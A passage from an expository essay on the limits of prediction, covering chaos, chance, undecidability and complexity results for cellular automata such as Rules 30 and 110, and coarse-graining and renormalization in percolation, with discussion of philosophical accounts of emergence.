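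Rule 30's table is almost as simple. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Because of the "at least one" condition, addition alone can't produce the next row, and Zwirn and Delahaye could see no reasonable way to find the *n*th row directly. This is some evidence that Rule 30 is irreducible, but much weaker than a proof.

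### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow until they ruin the forecast. A standard example is the logistic map, a crude model of a population that grows when it is small and crashes when it is crowded. If *x* is the population as a fraction of the maximum, next year's value is 4*x*(1 − *x*).

The logistic map has an exact formula. Write the starting value as *x*₀ = sin²θ. Then the next value is

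4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ).

Each step doubles the angle, so after *n* steps *x*ₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ). Anyone who knows θ exactly can jump straight to the thousandth year.

However, nobody can measure a real population exactly, and doubling the angle also doubles any error in it. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 0.1 in about 30 steps, because 2³⁰ is about a billion, and soon afterwards the forecast is worthless. The formula doesn't avoid this problem, because it multiplies the error in θ by 2ⁿ. Each further step requires about one more binary digit of precision in the starting state, so forecasting ten more steps requires measuring that state about a thousand times more precisely.

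More computing power helps only by reducing rounding error. An ordinary computer that stores about 16 decimal digits loses track of the true path after roughly 50 steps, even if the starting state was measured perfectly. Storing more digits fixes this, but only if the extra digits of the starting state are known.

The distribution of values is far easier to predict than the path. From almost any starting value, the logistic map spends about 20 per cent of its steps below 0.1 and another 20 per cent above 0.9. A forecaster can therefore predict how often the population will crash in the long run without being able to predict whether it will crash in year 100.

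Wolfram similarly distinguishes chaos, where prediction fails because information is missing, from irreducibility, where prediction takes a great deal of work even with all the information. The logistic map is chaotic but has a short formula. The R pentomino starts as five cells that anyone can copy without error, but Bedau knew of no way to find out what happens to it except to run it.

### Chance

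If individual choices depend on chance, even a perfect measurement of the starting state does not determine the outcome. But chance has little effect on the overall share when many people choose independently. Suppose *N* people each choose between messaging apps A and B by tossing a fair coin. About half will choose B, with a standard deviation of 50/√*N* percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 people and 0.5 points for 10,000. Most of the individual deviations cancel out, so the share becomes more predictable as the population grows.

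Feedback can prevent this. Suppose that apps A and B begin with one user each, and every newcomer picks an existing user at random and installs the same app. This process is called a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour.

The first two newcomers both choose A with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that they both choose B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, after *n* newcomers, every possible number of new B users from 0 to *n* is equally likely. As the population grows, each newcomer changes B's share less, so the share settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The standard deviation of the share is about 29 percentage points whether the population is ten thousand or ten billion.

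The distribution in this case is easy to calculate. The outcome of any one run is not predictable at the start, but it soon becomes more predictable. If 60 of the first 100 newcomers choose B, its final share will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 60 per cent. Feedback also reduces predictability less when it starts late. If each app already has 100 users when the copying begins, the standard deviation of the final share is only about 3.5 percentage points.

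### The Music Lab experiment

A real market runs only once, which makes it hard to tell whether a hit could have been a flop. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, therefore created a market they could run several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked, rate them and download them.

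The researchers ran two experiments, with 7,149 and 7,192 participants. In each, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others went into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

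In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, participants in the worlds saw them listed from most to least downloaded, which made the feedback much stronger. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants in the worlds had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular song in the first experiment and almost 50 per cent in the second.

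Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the eight worlds in the first experiment, and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. In the second experiment's independent group, it was 0.19.

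Success also became less predictable, as measured by the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. In both experiments, this was larger than the difference between two random halves of the independent group, which shows how much variation sampling alone would produce. It was about 50 per cent higher in the second experiment than in the first, though the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.06). The differences levelled off as more people took part, much as in a Pólya urn, and Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not eliminate them.

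Quality still affected success, since the songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's average success across the eight worlds was closely related to its appeal in the independent group. A forecaster could have predicted that average fairly well and still been wrong about many songs in any one world.

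In a later reanalysis described by MIT News, Coco Krumme and colleagues found a signal of quality consistent across the worlds. They suggest the site's layout may explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence does. This is plausible for the second experiment, where popular songs were also the easiest to find. It is less convincing for the first, where each participant saw the songs in a random order and the worlds still diverged more than the halves of the independent group.

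Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 mostly older people in two worlds and an independent group. Social influence again made success less predictable, though apparently by less than before. They suspect the effect was smaller because these participants each listened to about twice as many songs, so fewer good songs went unnoticed. If so, the strength of the effect depends on how people search and whether they copy others.

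### What would help

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a follow-up to Music Lab in which researchers inverted the songs' true popularity and showed the false figures to participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A published forecast that a song will be a hit could make it one in the same way.

Many real systems combine several of these problems, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

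| Source of unpredictability | More computing power | Better measurement | More runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducibility | Gives the answer sooner, but the computer still has to do nearly all the steps | No help if the starting state is already known exactly | No help for a single starting state, because every run is identical |
| Chaos | Reduces rounding errors, but cannot make up for an imprecise start | Extends the forecast, by about one step per doubling of precision in the logistic map | Runs from slightly different starts show the range of outcomes |
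| Chance | Makes the distribution quicker to calculate | Early results narrow the range when feedback makes them last | Show the distribution, but not which outcome will happen |
| Self-affecting forecasts | Helps only if the model includes people's reactions to the forecast | Helps if it shows how people react to forecasts | Help only if people in each run see the forecast |

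## What is proved about the difficulty of prediction

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 or Rule 110 is irreducible, but mathematicians have proved other limits on prediction. No general method can answer some questions about the future of a simple system, even with unlimited time. Simulation can answer others, but probably no method is dramatically faster than simulation in every case.

### The halting problem

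Some computer programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for any given program and input. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

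This limit also applies to universal systems, because they can imitate any program. Suppose a procedure turns any program into a starting state from which a certain pattern appears if and only if the program halts. Anyone who could always predict whether the pattern will appear could then solve the halting problem.

In *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, Cook proved Wolfram's 1985 conjecture that Rule 110 is universal. In a later paper, he wrote out the full procedure for turning any Turing machine into a row of 0s and 1s from which Rule 110 eventually produces the sequence 01101001101000 if and only if the machine halts.

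The recipe goes through a very simple kind of computer called a cyclic tag system, which has a word made of 0s and 1s and a list of shorter words. At each step it deletes the first symbol of the word. If that symbol was a 1, it also adds the current list entry to the end. It then moves on to the next entry, returning to the top after the last. Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, gives an example with the list 001, 01, 11:

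| Step | Word | First symbol | Current list entry | New word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011 | 0 | 001 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 01 | 101 |
| 3 | 101 | 1 | 11 | 0111 |
| 4 | 0111 | 0 | 001 | 111 |

In Rule 110, groups of gliders represent the symbols, and their collisions delete symbols and add new ones. The word starts in the middle of the row, and the list repeats endlessly to its right. A repeating pattern on the left supplies gliders that fix newly added symbols in place.

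The proof needs these endless patterns. If a finite pattern is surrounded only by 0s, Rule 110 keeps its right edge fixed and moves its left edge out by one cell per step. A pattern 5 cells wide can therefore turn into a given pattern 12 cells wide only after exactly seven steps, and simulating those steps shows whether it does. Neary notes that whether one state ever leads to another is decidable in this setting, meaning that an algorithm always answers the question correctly.

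### Moore's particle and Kari's theorem

In chaotic systems, prediction fails because nobody can measure the starting state precisely enough. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that it can fail even when the starting state is known exactly. According to *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (2026), he designed a three-dimensional arrangement of forces in which a single moving particle can simulate a universal Turing machine. Almost every question about the particle's long-run behaviour is then undecidable.

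The digits of the position of Moore's particle serve as the Turing machine's tape. The forces stretch and fold the space around the particle, which shifts the digits along, much as doubling the angle in the logistic map shifts its binary digits by one place. The logistic map has an exact formula for its later states, but no general formula of this kind exists for Moore's particle. The construction is fragile because an unlimited tape needs unlimited digits, and even the slightest disturbance would scramble the distant ones. Researchers have since found universal computation in some learning rules for games.

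The limit set of a cellular automaton contains every configuration that can still occur after arbitrarily many steps, whatever the starting state. Jarkko Kari proved in 1994 that every non-trivial property of limit sets is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some automata's limit sets have the property and others' do not. For example, the limit set contains just one configuration if every start eventually leads to all 0s. No algorithm can therefore determine from the rule table, for every rule, whether everything will die out, although the answer is obvious for many individual rules.

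These outcomes are not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense. As *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* points out, the micro rule and the starting state still logically determine them, even though no algorithm can compute them in every case.

Undecidability also requires unlimited space. A ring of 100 cells with two states each has 2¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, so it must eventually repeat one, and simulating it up to that point answers every question about its future. But this may take as many as 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps, so for a finite population the question is how much computation a prediction takes.

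### Predicting Rule 110 for *t* steps

Complexity theorists measure computational work by how fast it grows with the length of the input. Three complexity classes are relevant here, and each includes the one above it.

| Class | What is enough to solve the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NC | Time that grows like a power of the logarithm of the input length, on a polynomial number of parallel processors | The state of a cell in Rule 90 after *t* steps |
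| P | Time that grows like a power of the input length | The state of a cell in Rule 110 after *t* steps |
| PSPACE | Memory that grows like a power of the input length, with no limit on time | Whether a ring of cells ever reaches a given configuration |

In Neary's version of the Rule 110 problem, the input is a starting row, the position of a cell and the number *t*, written as *t* separate marks, so the input is at least *t* symbols long. The cell's state after *t* steps depends only on the starting states of that cell and the *t* cells on either side, so a computer can find it with about *t*² updates. The problem is therefore in P, because the number of updates grows no faster than the square of the input's length.

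With a processor for every cell, simulating *t* steps takes *t* rounds. A method in NC would be far quicker for large *t*. For example, if its time grew as the square of the binary logarithm of *t*, a million steps would take about 400 rounds, times a constant, because the binary logarithm of a million is about 20.

*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) proves that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which makes a prediction method in NC unlikely. P-complete problems are the hardest in P because every other problem in P can easily be converted into any one of them. If Rule 110 had a method in NC, so would every problem in P, and the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) states its conclusion on the condition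 that they do.

Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal was not enough to show that predicting it is hard, because his method could take about 2ᵗ steps of Rule 110 to simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine. Even a predictor that needed only log *n* steps to predict *n* steps of Rule 110 would then take about *t* steps, which is no faster than running the Turing machine itself. Neary and Woods found a method in which the number of Rule 110 steps grows only polynomially with *t*.

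Their theorem allows smaller speed-ups. In Rule 110, any block of 30 cells determines the states of its middle 10 cells ten steps later. A computer can store these results in a table of about a billion entries and use it to advance the row ten steps at a time. A tenfold speed-up would be useful for forecasting, and P-completeness doesn't rule out much larger ones.

Questions about the indefinite future of a finite system can be harder still. A computer can find out whether a ring of *n* cells ever reaches a given configuration by simulating it, storing only the current row and a step counter. This takes little memory but up to 2ⁿ steps. For some rules the problem is PSPACE-complete, because the ring can act as a computer with *n* cells of memory, and the configuration it reaches can encode that computer's answer. A method that was always fast for such a rule would solve every problem in PSPACE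 quickly. Again, nobody has proved that this is impossible, though almost everyone expects it to be. The problem is easy for other rules, such as the majority rule, under which the ring of 1,001 people always settles within 500 weeks.

### A population that reacts to a poll

The theorem whose setting most closely resembles a population reacting to public information is in *On the Predictability of Coupled Automata* (Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1991). It concerns *n* identical automata, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step, a global rule turns the number of automata in each state into one signal, 0 or 1, which all of them receive. Each automaton then moves to a new state that depends only on its current state and the signal. Buss and colleagues compare the automata to citizens with different moods, and the global rule to a government that acts on opinion polls.

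Buss and colleagues call the system predictable if the time needed to compute every automaton's state after *T* steps grows only polynomially with the number of automata, the number of states each can be in, and log *T*. Simulating all *T* steps is too slow to qualify, because *T* grows exponentially with log *T*. When *T* is a million, its base-2 logarithm is only about 20.

How hard the system is to predict depends on whether relabelling the states changes the global rule. Buss and colleagues proved that prediction takes polynomial time for every rule that relabelling leaves unchanged, such as "send 1 if any state contains three or more automata". It is PSPACE-complete for every other rule, such as "send 1 if exactly five automata are in state 1".

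Their example of an easy case has four automata and four states. The signal is 1 if every state is occupied or some state contains at least three automata, and 0 otherwise. When the signal is 1, automata in states 1, 2, 3 and 4 move to states 2, 3, 4 and 2 respectively. When it is 0, they move to states 4, 1, 4 and 3.

| Step | States of the four automata | Group sizes | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
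| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 1 | 1 |

Step 6 repeats step 3, so from then on the automata cycle through the same three arrangements. Since 1,000,000 and 4 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, the arrangement after a million steps is the same as after four, which is 2, 4, 2, 2.

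The general proof works the same way. Two automata in the same state receive the same signal, so they will always share a state afterwards. Groups of automata that share a state can therefore merge but never split. Because the symmetric rule depends only on the sizes of the groups, the signal can change only when groups merge. If there are *s* states, fewer than *s* mergers can happen. Between mergers the signal is constant, so each automaton enters a loop within *s* steps. If no groups have merged by then, none ever will. Simulating at most *s*² steps is therefore enough. With 100 states that is 10,000 steps, however large *T* is.

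Rules that single out a state are hard to predict because they let the automata work together as a computer. In the proof, the automata start in groups of two different sizes, and the signal shows which size of group is in one special state. Groups of one size serve as markers. Some record the symbols on a Turing machine's tape and the instruction it is about to carry out. Another counts down by moving one state at a time towards the special state, and the signal changes when it arrives. The automata receive only this signal, so the length of the wait before it changes has to carry the information. The construction sets the length of each wait so that all the other markers end up in the right places for the machine's next instruction.

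Buss and colleagues remark that, unless the government knows a lot about its citizens, only policies that ignore the differences between moods seem to keep the population predictable. The theorem supports this only if there are many moods. Buss and colleagues also show that prediction is easy for every rule if the number of moods, or the number of people, has a fixed limit. With three moods, even a billion people form at most three groups, each in one of three moods. That gives at most 3³ = 27 arrangements, so the population starts repeating itself within 27 steps.

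The hard cases therefore need many automata, many states, and automata built for the purpose. A population that ignored the signal would be easy to predict under any rule. Buss and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide for every rule whether it has the symmetry.

### The Rule 30 prizes

Rule 30 is a good test of how much mathematicians can prove about a single starting state. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column of the pattern that grows from one black cell. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest* lists them:

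- Does the column never become periodic?
- Do the two colours occur equally often on average?
- Does computing the *n*th cell take at least on the order of *n* steps of work?

*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) reports that simulation had shown no repetition in the first billion steps of Rule 30, but only a proof can settle what happens after that.

All three questions were still open in September 2026. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column cannot settle on one colour forever, but every longer repeating cycle remains possible. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) gives some evidence against a shortcut that compares binary digits, like the one for Rule 90. A machine that read the binary digits of *n* one by one, starting from the last, and then gave the colour of the *n*th cell would need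 at least 8,191 internal states. This does not rule out larger machines of that type or other methods.

Even a "yes" to the third question would not prove Rule 30 irreducible. Simulating *n* steps takes about *n*² cell updates, so a method that takes about *n* steps of work could still exist, and it would be far faster. Wolfram writes on Wolfram Science, his book's website, that he strongly suspects Rule 30 has no method in NC either, but that nobody knows how to establish this for certain.

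### Does "hard" mean "unpredictable"?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that results of this kind rule out prediction only by impossibly high standards, which no real forecast meets. The halting problem rules out a single method that works for every input. Results about how the amount of computation grows apply as the number of steps increases without limit. Results about exact answers leave room for approximate ones. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2003) found that even some irreducible processes can be predicted in less detail.

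Tabatabaei Ghomi discusses the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a number of towns. The problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. He cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to solve it for 100 towns, but he argues that good approximate routes are easy to find.

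The estimate seems to assume that the demon tries every route. Existing software usually finds the shortest route through 100 towns in seconds and proves that it is the shortest, which supports his argument even better than approximate solutions do. But he goes too far when he writes that only the exact solution of an NP-hard problem is intractable. If the distances between towns can be any numbers, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a route at most a thousand times as long as the shortest.

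He uses this argument to pose a dilemma for Bedau and Huneman, who both rely on irreducibility to make emergence objective. Take the position of the ball in a pinball machine, which seems to have no simple formula:

- If predicting the position means predicting it perfectly, it is unpredictable, but so is everything else in nature. Every physical system would be emergent, and the term would be useless.
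- If a very good prediction is enough, irreducibility no longer rules it out. A "pinball genius" might manage it, and whether the position counted as emergent would depend on how much error someone was willing to accept.

Huneman also requires an emergent process to show stable patterns at a higher level. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this helps only if emergence becomes a matter of degree, measured by how much detail one has to give up before prediction becomes possible. He considers treating emergence this way a step in the right direction, but irreducibility does not measure such degrees.

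Bedau has a good reply to the first half of the dilemma. His definition concerns what follows from the micro facts, and within a model many outcomes can be derived exactly without simulation. For example, the position of an ideal pendulum is *A* cos(*ωt*), and a lone glider's position in the Game of Life is also easy to calculate. Demanding exact answers therefore makes emergence a property of models, but it doesn't make everything emergent. A traffic jam could be weakly emergent in an exact model of traffic even if a rough formula predicted real jams well enough.

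Bedau can also reply that many questions about macro outcomes, such as whether the R pentomino stops growing, have yes-or-no answers that can't be approximated. For questions that do allow approximation, whether a shortcut exists is still objective once someone has chosen the target and the acceptable error.

These replies save Bedau's definition, but he still cannot use the theorems to show that a particular outcome is weakly emergent. The theorems are about methods that must work for a whole class of inputs. For one starting state and one yes-or-no question, a program that prints the correct answer is as fast as any program can be. Someone must still find out which answer to print, and theorems about whole classes cannot show that simulation is the only way to do so.

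## Coarse-graining and universality

The theorems about Rule 110 concern exact, cell-by-cell prediction. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked how much easier prediction becomes when forecasters give up some detail. In 2004, and at greater length in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary automata. Coarse-graining means replacing groups of cells with fewer variables that follow their own rule. Physicists repeat this step in a method called renormalization to explain why systems made of very different parts can behave alike on a large scale.

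### From cells to blocks

Israeli and Goldenfeld's procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells. Run the original rule for *N* steps on every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, and record what the middle block becomes.
2. Choose a projection, which assigns each of the 2ᴺ possible blocks to one of a smaller number of coarse states.
3. Check that the middle block's coarse state after *N* steps depends only on the coarse states of the three blocks at the start. If it does, the coarse states have their own rule. If it doesn't, try another projection or block size.

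A projection that passes the check meets Carroll and Parola's condition for emergence exactly, for every starting row. *N* steps of the original rule then match one step of the coarse rule.

One of their examples is Rule 146, whose rows look random. Under this rule, a 1 stays 1 only if both its neighbours are 1, and a 0 becomes 1 only if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Each block of three cells has a coarse state, which is 1 for the block 111 and 0 for the other seven possible blocks.

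Checking this projection does not require going through all 512 arrangements of nine cells. Suppose three adjacent cells all become 1. If the middle cell had been 0, one of its neighbours would have been 1, and a 1 beside a 0 becomes 0. So the middle cell was 1, which means both its neighbours were 1, and those could only stay 1 if the next cells out were also 1. Three 1s in a row therefore always come from five one step earlier, seven two steps earlier, and nine, or three whole blocks, three steps earlier. So a coarse cell is 1 after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were 1 at the start. This is Rule 128, under which runs of 1s shrink from both ends and everything else is 0.

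The coarse rule is exact and very easy to predict, but it leaves out most of what Rule 146 does. In a random starting row, one block in eight is 111, but after six steps only about one in 33,000 is. The coarse row is then almost entirely 0, while the underlying cells still produce patterns that look random.

Coarse-graining works better for Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves right whenever the next cell is empty. If each pair of cells is described only by the number of cars in it (zero, one or two), these three coarse states follow their own update rule and roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

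### How much the coarse rule keeps

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110, which is universal. They found none for Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 or for the 12 equivalent rules made by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because an irreducible system can still be predictable at a coarse enough scale.

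The result for Rule 110 is much weaker than it sounds, because it predicts only that the pattern 01010 will not appear after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the cells into blocks of five and set a block's coarse state to 1 if it was 01010 and to 0 otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every coarse cell is 0 after one coarse step and stays 0, which makes the coarse rule Rule 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this example trivial.

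The same trick accounts for nearly all of the 240. According to Wolfram's *Surjectivity and injectivity*, only 30 of the 256 rules can produce every possible row. Each of the other 226 has a pattern it never produces, so with large enough blocks it can be mapped to Rule 0 in the same way. All 16 failures are among the 30. The remaining 14 are rules like Rule 90, which add some of the three cells modulo 2 and in some cases then swap 0 and 1, and these have shortcuts even without coarse-graining. Since 226 + 14 = 240, the total would have been the same if none of the 226 had a better coarse-graining than Rule 0.

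Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched more efficiently and covered every block size up to seven. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, but none for the 16 rules that earlier searches had failed to coarse-grain. It is still unknown whether Rule 30 has any coarse-graining.

Rule 110 also has coarse-grainings that lose nothing important. Using blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced the number of possible blocks from 4,096 by 1,131 through merging, without affecting the long-run behaviour. But a coarse rule that reproduces all of Rule 110's long-run behaviour is just as hard to predict.

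Some cases lie in between. Albert and Culik designed a universal automaton with 14 states per cell. If the unused entries of its rule table are filled in suitably, it has a four-state coarse-graining in which no coarse cell ever changes. This coarse-graining shows where three kinds of lasting structure are and ignores the complicated activity around them. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton in which each cell carries a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits easily. The example is contrived, since the letters and digits never interact, but it proves that a universal automaton can have a predictable part that is less trivial than Rule 0.

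Whether a coarse-graining is useful depends on the prediction target. *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2014) defines a good macro description as one that predicts chosen quantities accurately with little computation. *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (2016) sets out the same framework as three maps: one from micro states to macro states, one that moves the macro states forward in time, and one from macro states to the quantity of interest. Israeli and Goldenfeld's check covers only the first two maps. The Rule 0 description of Rule 110 passes this check and takes almost no computation, but nobody can recover a quantity of interest from a row of 0s.

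For populations of agents, the quantity to predict may be a comparison, such as how much a group gains when its members can communicate. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) study this gain in *Renormalized Cellular Intelligence*. Suppose a task needs two pieces of information and each of two agents has one. A coarse description that merges the agents gives the merged agent both pieces, so it no longer needs to communicate. Even if the coarse dynamics are exactly right, they no longer show the benefit of communication. Wu and colleagues also reduced five trained models of interacting cells from eight variables per cell to five. Communication still helped by more than the margin they had set in advance, but the reduced models failed their tests of whether the dynamics and decisions matched the originals.

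### A renormalization calculation

Renormalization can be worked through in full for percolation, the study of how random connections form clusters. The sites lie on a huge triangular lattice, and each has six neighbours. Each site is black with probability *p* and white otherwise, independently of the others, and neighbouring black sites belong to the same cluster. If the black sites are people who would pass a rumour to their neighbours, a rumour that starts with one of them reaches that person's whole cluster.

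When *p* is small, all clusters are small. Above a threshold *p*c, one cluster stretches across the whole lattice. As *p* approaches the threshold from below, the typical width ξ of the larger clusters grows as

ξ ∝ |*p* − *p*c|^(−ν).

The exponent ν can be estimated without generating a single lattice. The calculation appears in *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015), among other places.

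1. Group the sites into triangles of three, and replace each triangle with one new site that is black if at least two of the three are black. All three are black with probability *p*³, and exactly two are black with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). A new site is therefore black with probability *p*′ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.
2. Find the values of *p* that this step leaves unchanged. Setting *p*′ = *p* gives *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so they are 0, 1/2 and 1. At 0 the lattice is all white and at 1 it is all black. The threshold is 1/2.
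3. Find how fast a small deviation from 1/2 grows. The slope of *p*′ is 6*p* − 6*p*², which is 3/2 at *p* = 1/2, so each round of grouping multiplies the deviation by about 3/2.
4. Compare the widths. The new sites are √3 times as far apart as the old ones, so a cluster is √3 times narrower when measured in new sites. For the formula to hold before and after grouping, (3/2)^ν must equal √3. This gives ν = ln √3 / ln(3/2) ≈ 1.355.

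Repeating the first step shows how two lattices that start almost alike end up completely different:

| Rounds of grouping | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 0.490 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.388 | 0.261 | 0.075 |
| Just above the threshold | 0.510 | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.612 | 0.739 | 0.925 |

After ten rounds, each site represents 59,049 original sites. The calculation is a shortcut because the amount of work doesn't depend on the size of the lattice.

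The exact value of ν is 4/3, so the estimate is only 1.6 per cent too high, as *Quantum site percolation on triangular lattice and the integer quantum Hall effect* (2008) points out. The estimate is not exact because percolation depends on connections, which the majority rule does not track. Two neighbouring triangles can both count as black even though none of their black sites touch. *Scaling Properties, Fractals, and the Renormalisation Group Approach to Percolation* (2007) makes a similar point about majority rules.

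The threshold of 1/2 is exactly right for this lattice, but that is weak evidence for the method. The majority rule treats black and white alike, so it gives 1/2 for any lattice whose blocks have an odd number of sites, even though the true threshold on a square lattice, for example, is about 0.593.

### Why most details drop out

The square lattice nevertheless has the same exponent ν as the triangular one, so a detail such as lattice geometry can shift the threshold without changing ν.

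Suppose the triangular lattice also has a few links between sites that are not neighbours. Let *s* measure their effect, let *d* = *p* − 1/2, and suppose each round of grouping changes *d* to 1.5*d* + *s* and *s* to *s*/2. These numbers are invented, but real calculations often have this form. The sum *d* + *s* becomes 1.5*d* + 1.5*s*, so each round multiplies it by 1.5, whatever *s* was at the start.

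The lattice is at its threshold when *d* + *s* is zero, so the threshold is now 1/2 − *s*. The extra links make it easier for a cluster to stretch across the lattice, but they change neither the factor of 3/2 nor the √3 change in distance, and ν depends only on those two. After ten rounds, *s* is about a thousandth of its original size.

Physicists call a detail irrelevant if repeated grouping shrinks its effect to nothing, and relevant if grouping makes the effect grow. Systems that differ only in irrelevant details approach the same fixed point and form a universality class. This sense of universality is unrelated to Rule 110's ability to carry out any computation. One feature that matters is the number of dimensions. Along a line, for example, percolation has no threshold below *p* = 1, for the same reason that the post on a ring had no tipping point.

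### What universality explains

Magnets and fluids have the same exponents near their critical points, although their parts have little in common. The philosopher Robert Batterman thinks that renormalization explains this by showing that the details of those parts do not matter, and that the explanation needs deliberate distortions, such as treating a finite piece of iron as infinitely large. Rodriguez (2021) describes this as Batterman's main insight and names Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger as critics.

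Critics object that the explanation works in the ordinary way, by finding what the systems have in common. Both lattices in the percolation example, for instance, are two-dimensional and link sites only to nearby sites. The critics seem right that common features are needed, because without them nothing would explain why ν is 4/3. But Batterman is right to emphasise showing that the remaining differences shrink, because a list of common features would not explain much without this step.

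His claim about infinity is harder to defend because, strictly speaking, a finite lattice has no sharp threshold. Thirteen rounds of grouping reduce a lattice of 1.6 million sites to a single site. However, if *p* is close enough to 1/2, it stays close for most of those rounds, which is enough to explain why large finite systems behave so similarly.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the explanation can be reduced to facts about the parts. *Universality Reduced* (2022) argues that it can, since facts about the parts explain why critical systems look alike at every scale, but that scientists should still keep the higher-level explanation. Morita (2026), in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, argues that universality alone does not determine whether an explanation can be reduced. The ideal gas law also holds for many different gases, but only because physicists start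 by assuming that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. To explain critical phenomena, they start with complicated systems and use renormalization to discover which details they can ignore. Morita therefore counts critical phenomena, when explained this way, as emergent. On Bedau's definition, an exponent that someone can derive on paper is not weakly emergent, so Morita and Bedau use "emergent" for nearly opposite situations.

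### What renormalization cannot predict

Universality holds only near a transition. When *p* is 0.3, cluster sizes depend on the lattice, and no exponent describes them. Even near a transition, exponents are only partly useful for forecasting. For a post on a social network, an exponent might describe how quickly the typical cascade grows as β approaches the tipping point. It would not give the value of β at the tipping point, the size of any particular cascade, or how many hours the spread takes, because those depend on details that coarse-graining removes.

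Sometimes nobody can work out where repeated grouping leads. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) studies a macro property of quantum systems on a grid, namely whether exciting a system out of its lowest-energy state always takes at least some fixed amount of energy, however large the grid is. Earlier work had proved that this is undecidable. The paper constructs a renormalization procedure in which a computer can easily carry out each round. The system always approaches one of two fixed points, one for each answer, but no algorithm can determine in every case which one.

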